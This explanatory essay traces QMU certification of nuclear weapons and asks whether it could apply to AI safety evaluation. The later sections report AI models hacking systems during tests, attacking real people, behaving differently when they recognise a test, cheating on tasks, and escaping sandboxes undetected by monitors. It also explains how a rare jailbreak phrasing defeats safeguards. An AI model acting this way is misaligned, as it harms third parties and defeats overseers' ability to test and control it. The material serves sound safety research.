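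The committee wanted common definitions but not a single method. It agreed with NNSA that competition between methods could help the laboratories discover which worked best. This required comparing the methods, however, and the committee had seen no organized attempt to do so. Neither NNSA nor any of the laboratories had finished its guidance on QMU. Without written methods, an outside reviewer would find it hard to tell whether two results differed because of the physics or the procedure.

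### Certifying a design that no one has tested

NNSA hoped that QMU would also let it certify entirely new designs. Its Reliable Replacement Warhead program aimed to replace aging weapons with ones easier to build, maintain and certify. The first project was a missile warhead. Existing missile warheads had relatively low ratios of margin to uncertainty because their designers had to get the most yield from the least weight. Livermore's proposed replacement, the WR-1, gave up some of that efficiency for a larger margin.

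In *QMU and the RRW Program*, a National Academies committee concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) without a nuclear test if it was "close" to designs that had already worked in tests. The laboratories would have to show that the new design rested on well-understood physics and resembled successful designs in key ways, and fill any gaps with non-nuclear experiments. The committee strongly preferred interpolation to extrapolation, so a new primary should lie between two successful designs rather than beyond them. It also wanted ratios of margin to uncertainty above "3 or so".

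Relying on an untested weapon had some precedent. The United States used the Hiroshima bomb without testing it first. Designers at the time predicted yields to within a factor of two with no test data, but that accuracy would be unacceptable now.

The difficulty is that the laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness. The committee suggested adapting statistical tools such as the Mahalanobis distance:

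D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x lists the new design's features, μ is the average of those features in the tested designs, and S describes how the features vary together. With only one feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the new design and the average. The formula gives the same distance for a change in either direction, but the committee stressed that a change toward a cliff is much more dangerous than an equal change away from it. Any useful measure would therefore also depend on knowing where the cliffs are, and the committee expected it to still involve expert judgment. The committee proposed checking any definition of closeness against past failures and the changes that fixed them.

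Raising one margin could lower another, and new safety and security features could introduce failure modes that the older designs did not have. The National Academies therefore wanted the laboratories to re-examine every gate, not just the ones they had set out to improve.

The committee found the experimental plan for the WR-1 minimal, with a schedule that assumed success and left little time to resolve surprises. It suggested an experiment that ought to produce abnormal behavior, which would test the models more strongly than another expected success. It also wanted outside experts, possibly including British ones, to review the design with their own codes while there was still time to change it. Congress stopped funding the program before anyone built the warhead, so the laboratories never had to make the full case for closeness.

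### The condition of the test records

Any argument that a weapon is close to tested designs depends on good records of those tests. In a follow-up letter, the National Academy of Sciences (2009) reported that the laboratories were using these records carefully. Staff calculated what each instrument should have recorded, including the effects of its cables and sensors, and compared this with the original trace, rather than comparing a simulated yield with one inferred decades earlier. The work exposed errors in the data, earlier analyses and the simulations. It also showed that the two design laboratories were inferring systematically different yields from the tests' radioactive products.

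The archive itself was less orderly. Some original notebooks were missing, and some data were still in individual employees' safes. Staff filed corrections alongside the original records but had no formal system to ensure that everyone used the corrected versions. The committee also saw no systematic plan for off-site backups. Records of the earlier tests were the least complete, although these tests were more likely to include the failures that QMU analysts need to study.

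J. Mercer-Smith, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, was cataloguing several hundred underground tests so that new designers could find a weapon's "near neighbors." A test can be a near neighbor because its device resembled the weapon or because it revealed a sensitivity the weapon might share. The committee praised the catalogue but wanted younger scientists involved, and it urged the laboratories to reward staff for publishing their analyses in peer-reviewed journals, including classified ones. New designers would need to know how experts had interpreted the tests, as well as what was measured.

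### What changed afterward

GAO eventually closed all five of its 2006 recommendations as implemented. NNSA issued a QMU policy with common definitions for the three laboratories, which addressed one of the Research Council's main complaints. It also added QMU goals to its long-term plan, linked the laboratories' performance evaluations to QMU milestones, and cited further reviews by Strategic Command in 2008 and JASON in 2009. These steps dealt mostly with management and do not show that the laboratories had learned to separate numerical errors from errors in the physics, or had agreed on a measure of closeness.

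The 2013 National Research Council committee rated the laboratories' basic research as excellent and reported that they had combined simulations and experiments to solve a problem that had long interested weapon designers. The committee was more worried about working conditions. Some scientists had to divide their time among five to seven projects, and some buildings at Livermore and Los Alamos were in poor condition. Staff at all three laboratories complained that safety procedures and reporting requirements made experiments slow and expensive.

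Those complaints matter because QMU depends on experiments to check the codes and on experienced people to interpret the results. The laboratories were still recruiting good young scientists, but the committee saw no clear path for developing the next generation of leaders in stockpile stewardship. It also asked how newcomers would get hands-on experience with matter at extreme pressures and temperatures.

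## Whether the method can be applied to AI systems

Developers of advanced AI have a problem like that of the weapons laboratories, because they cannot safely produce the worst failures of their systems in a test. Yet few people have proposed using QMU for AI. An episode of the podcast *AI Stress Test* compares stockpile stewardship with AI safety thresholds, but no developer or regulator appears to have published a QMU analysis of an AI model. Most related work draws on other kinds of engineering, so any detailed account of how QMU would apply to AI is extrapolation.

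### Lessons from other kinds of engineering

The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* makes the closest argument. Its author is a physicist who once worked alongside people who built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The builders knew exactly what each device had to do and under what conditions. Their models predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they designed tests to produce data that might expose errors in the models, rather than only a pass or fail result.

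The physicist doubted that anyone could do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run a company by itself. No one can write a specification for work that no one has thought of yet. But the physicist argued that AGI, like the solar sensor, would have to work the first time. On this view, the engineers' practices are a bare minimum, even though nobody knows how to apply them to AGI.

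*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* recommends NASA's sequence of missions as a model, because each flight had to meet set criteria before the next could go ahead. Apollo 10, for instance, came within 15 kilometers of the Moon's surface without landing. Gradual steps help if there are warning signs before a failure, but they help less if failure comes suddenly once a threshold is crossed. One physicist gave the example of the worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb with a tenth of the yield, and then one with a fifth, would not make the full-sized test safe.

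Nuclear engineers have studied the narrower problem of errors in machine learning models that predict physical quantities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) traces these errors to noisy or sparse training data, extrapolation, imperfect model design and randomness in training. Engineers can often check such a prediction against a measurement, but they have no comparable measurement of what a general-purpose model would do with an opportunity it has never had.

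### Why the comparison is plausible

A developer cannot release a model to find out whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Testing just before release may also be too late, because staff may already be using the model and thieves could steal it, as the evaluation organization METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

Realistic tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents took sustained action against real people outside the test. It resumed most testing around October 1, after tightening controls on internet access and adding real-time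 monitoring, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Developers therefore depend on partial tests, models and expert judgment, as the weapons laboratories do. The National Academy of Sciences observed that the resulting difficulties would probably arise under any certification method, so they are not in themselves a reason to reject QMU.

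### QMU's parts and their nearest equivalents in AI

The nearest equivalents to a performance measure are rates of misbehavior and scores on tests for dangerous capabilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes such tests as a large part of the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The funder Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that the existing tests were inadequate. It wanted tests that could show when a serious risk was present, as well as when it was absent.

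For AI systems, the equivalent of a threshold is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes revised thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Developers choose these thresholds, whereas physics determines the energy needed to ignite a fuel. Revising a capability threshold therefore changes the margin without any change to the model.

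It can also be unclear where the threshold lies, and without a threshold evaluators can't calculate a margin from a model's measured performance. Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, in a biology exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's second biology threshold, but asked what score would have crossed it.

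Developers often describe uncertainty in words. Anthropic's August report resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. Four lines of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the new models' training, and direct assessment of their behavior. Each alone supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

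Combining weaker judgments into a stronger one is reasonable if their errors are at least partly independent. The same condition makes QMU's gates difficult to combine. A tendency to behave well only in tests could make both the earlier and the new models look safer than they are. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

UK AISI has developed HiBayES, a statistical framework for numerical test results that accounts for how questions are grouped and how often testers repeat them. It addresses only part of the uncertainty. According to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety center, small changes in test conditions can greatly change a model's results.

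For an AI system, the counterpart of the watch list is the threat model, which describes how the system could cause serious harm. Anthropic claims in its report that its threat modeling is "sufficient", which amounts to saying that the watch list is complete enough. Nobody can directly test whether such a list is complete enough, either for AI or for warheads.

AI developers have far larger test archives than the weapons laboratories. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The scan found no incidents as serious as the four already known. But an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had found only three of those four, because it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. A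 large archive is useful only if investigators can find the failures in it. Outside researchers have smaller collections, such as UK AISI's results from more than 30 advanced systems.

Developers also rely on a form of closeness to tested designs when they argue from experience with earlier models. As with warheads, there is no accepted measure of how close two models are. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would be a cliff in QMU terms.

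Independent review is at an early stage. AISI and other outside groups test some models before release, but some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team received the unredacted version of an April 2026 risk report. The August report includes a review by Claude, which is useful for catching errors but hardly independent.

### A safeguard with no failures in 3,000 trials

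Suppose that a safeguard is meant to block a certain kind of dangerous request, and that it may fail in at most 0.5 percent of cases. Testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The best estimate of the failure rate is zero, so the margin is 0.5 percentage points. The uncertainty is 0.1 points, and M/U is about 5. That would be a comfortable ratio for a warhead, but here it covers only sampling error. Other assumptions give very different ratios, even if the testers still see no failures:

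| Assumption | Upper bound on failure rate | M/U |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent trials | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 independent trials | 0.01% | 50 |
| 300 requests, each in 10 wordings that all succeed or fail together | 1% | 0.5 |
| 3,000 independent trials, but failures are five times as common in real use | 0.5% | 1 |

The developer could raise the ratio to 50 just by running more trials, without learning anything about attackers. Suppose one unusual phrasing always defeats the safeguard but appears in only one of every 100,000 ordinary requests. A test of 3,000 random requests has a 97 percent chance of missing it. An attacker who discovers the phrasing can use it every time and face a safeguard with a failure rate of 100 percent.

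In a discussion of the engineering essay, the physicist called this the difference between reliability and robustness. A car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Language models can be very reliable at a specific task, but the physicist knew of none that was immune to "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

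### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a warhead, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognize a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) discusses its tests of advanced models before release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

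A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts contained internal signs that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's behavior changed.

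*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a small experiment by the blogger peralice, did measure a change. Models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The sentence reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. These results come from a single artificial task and a few days' work, but they show that two successive versions can respond differently to a test. Fable 5.2's nearly fivefold difference is about the size that would use up the safeguard's margin in the table.

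Safety evaluations can also underestimate how well a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

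Under QMU, the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use counts as part of the uncertainty, and it may be much larger than the sampling error. OpenAI has begun tracking this gap, but ordinary use can reveal it only for situations that occur often, and a model may rarely get a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

Evaluators can try to make the tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, and the models could not reliably tell the simulated work from records of real use. This is good evidence that realistic tests are possible, but the study predates Mythos 5.2, which may be harder to fool.

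Testers can also inspect a model's internal workings, whereas no one can inspect the inside of a warhead as it explodes. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, wants outside testers to have this access so that they can detect awareness that a model does not put into words. They could also alter the model's internal activity during a test and see whether its behavior changes.

Bad behavior in a test is still evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the model thinks the situation is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model behind an incident in AISI's cyber tests. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the real people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Good behavior in a test is weaker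 evidence, because a model that recognized the test might behave well whether or not it was safe.

Developers can also monitor models in use, so they would rely less on predictions from tests. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, which are meant to confine a model, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with below 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions, as 凤凰网科技 also reported.

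### Changing designs and shared faults

Warhead designs stay nearly fixed for decades, while AI models change every few months. Anthropic published risk assessments of new models in April, August and November 2026. A margin calculated for one model may soon describe a system that few people use. However, developers can test each new model millions of times, whereas the weapons laboratories cannot explode even one warhead. This testing is a real advantage for common failures, but it is less useful for failures that depend on an attacker's ingenuity or on circumstances that testers cannot safely create.

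The lack of a theory is a more serious obstacle. Weapons scientists have validated equations for much of what happens in a warhead, although their codes also contain fitted parameters. No comparable equations exist for calculating how an AI model will behave in a new situation. The physicist thought that no one could safely extrapolate from tests to very different conditions without a deep understanding of the system.

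One reader of the essay suggested borrowing accident-prevention methods that specify only the outcomes a system must avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. This would shorten the specification. The physicist had already considered a similar proposal, that AI should simply not break the law, and answered that nobody knows how to guarantee that either.

Another reader hoped to build a reliable whole from unreliable parts, as engineers do with computer networks. The reader's idea was that if 99.9 percent of the AI systems in a data center behaved well, they could keep the rest in check. But copies of one model share their faults, so their failures may not be independent, as in the stockpile where either every device works or none does. Using models from different companies would help only if their faults differed, and Järviniemi and colleagues found results similar to Mythos 5's in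 other companies' models.

### Whether safety thresholds need numbers

The readers also disagreed about where numbers would be useful. One thought developers could aim for a 99.99 percent success rate against certain kinds of attack, even if they could not quantify the safety of AI as a whole. The physicist agreed this was better than nothing but thought it inadequate for AI that would act independently in unfamiliar conditions. A ratio of margin to uncertainty could be meaningful for the narrower task of resisting certain attacks, if testers could define those attacks in advance.

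Other critics are more concerned about who decides how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on military uses of AI, accuses AI companies of replacing traditional safety methods with ill-defined alternatives and bypassing democratic decisions about risk. QMU would make a limit explicit but would not determine who should set it.

Without numbers, it is hard to tell how fast a margin is shrinking. In April 2026 Anthropic called the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives the direction of the change but not its size. Mowshowitz described judgments about Anthropic's risk categories as "a function of vibes", though he thought most of the resulting decisions were good. He also doubted that the company's method for assessing biological risk would detect a sudden jump in advance, and a more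 precise score would not necessarily fix that.

*Declare and Justify* proposes that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. For the safeguard, developers would have to explain why the 3,000 trials can be treated as independent, why the test requests resemble those an attacker would send, and why failures should be no more common in real use than in the trials. More trials of the same kind would not answer any of these questions.
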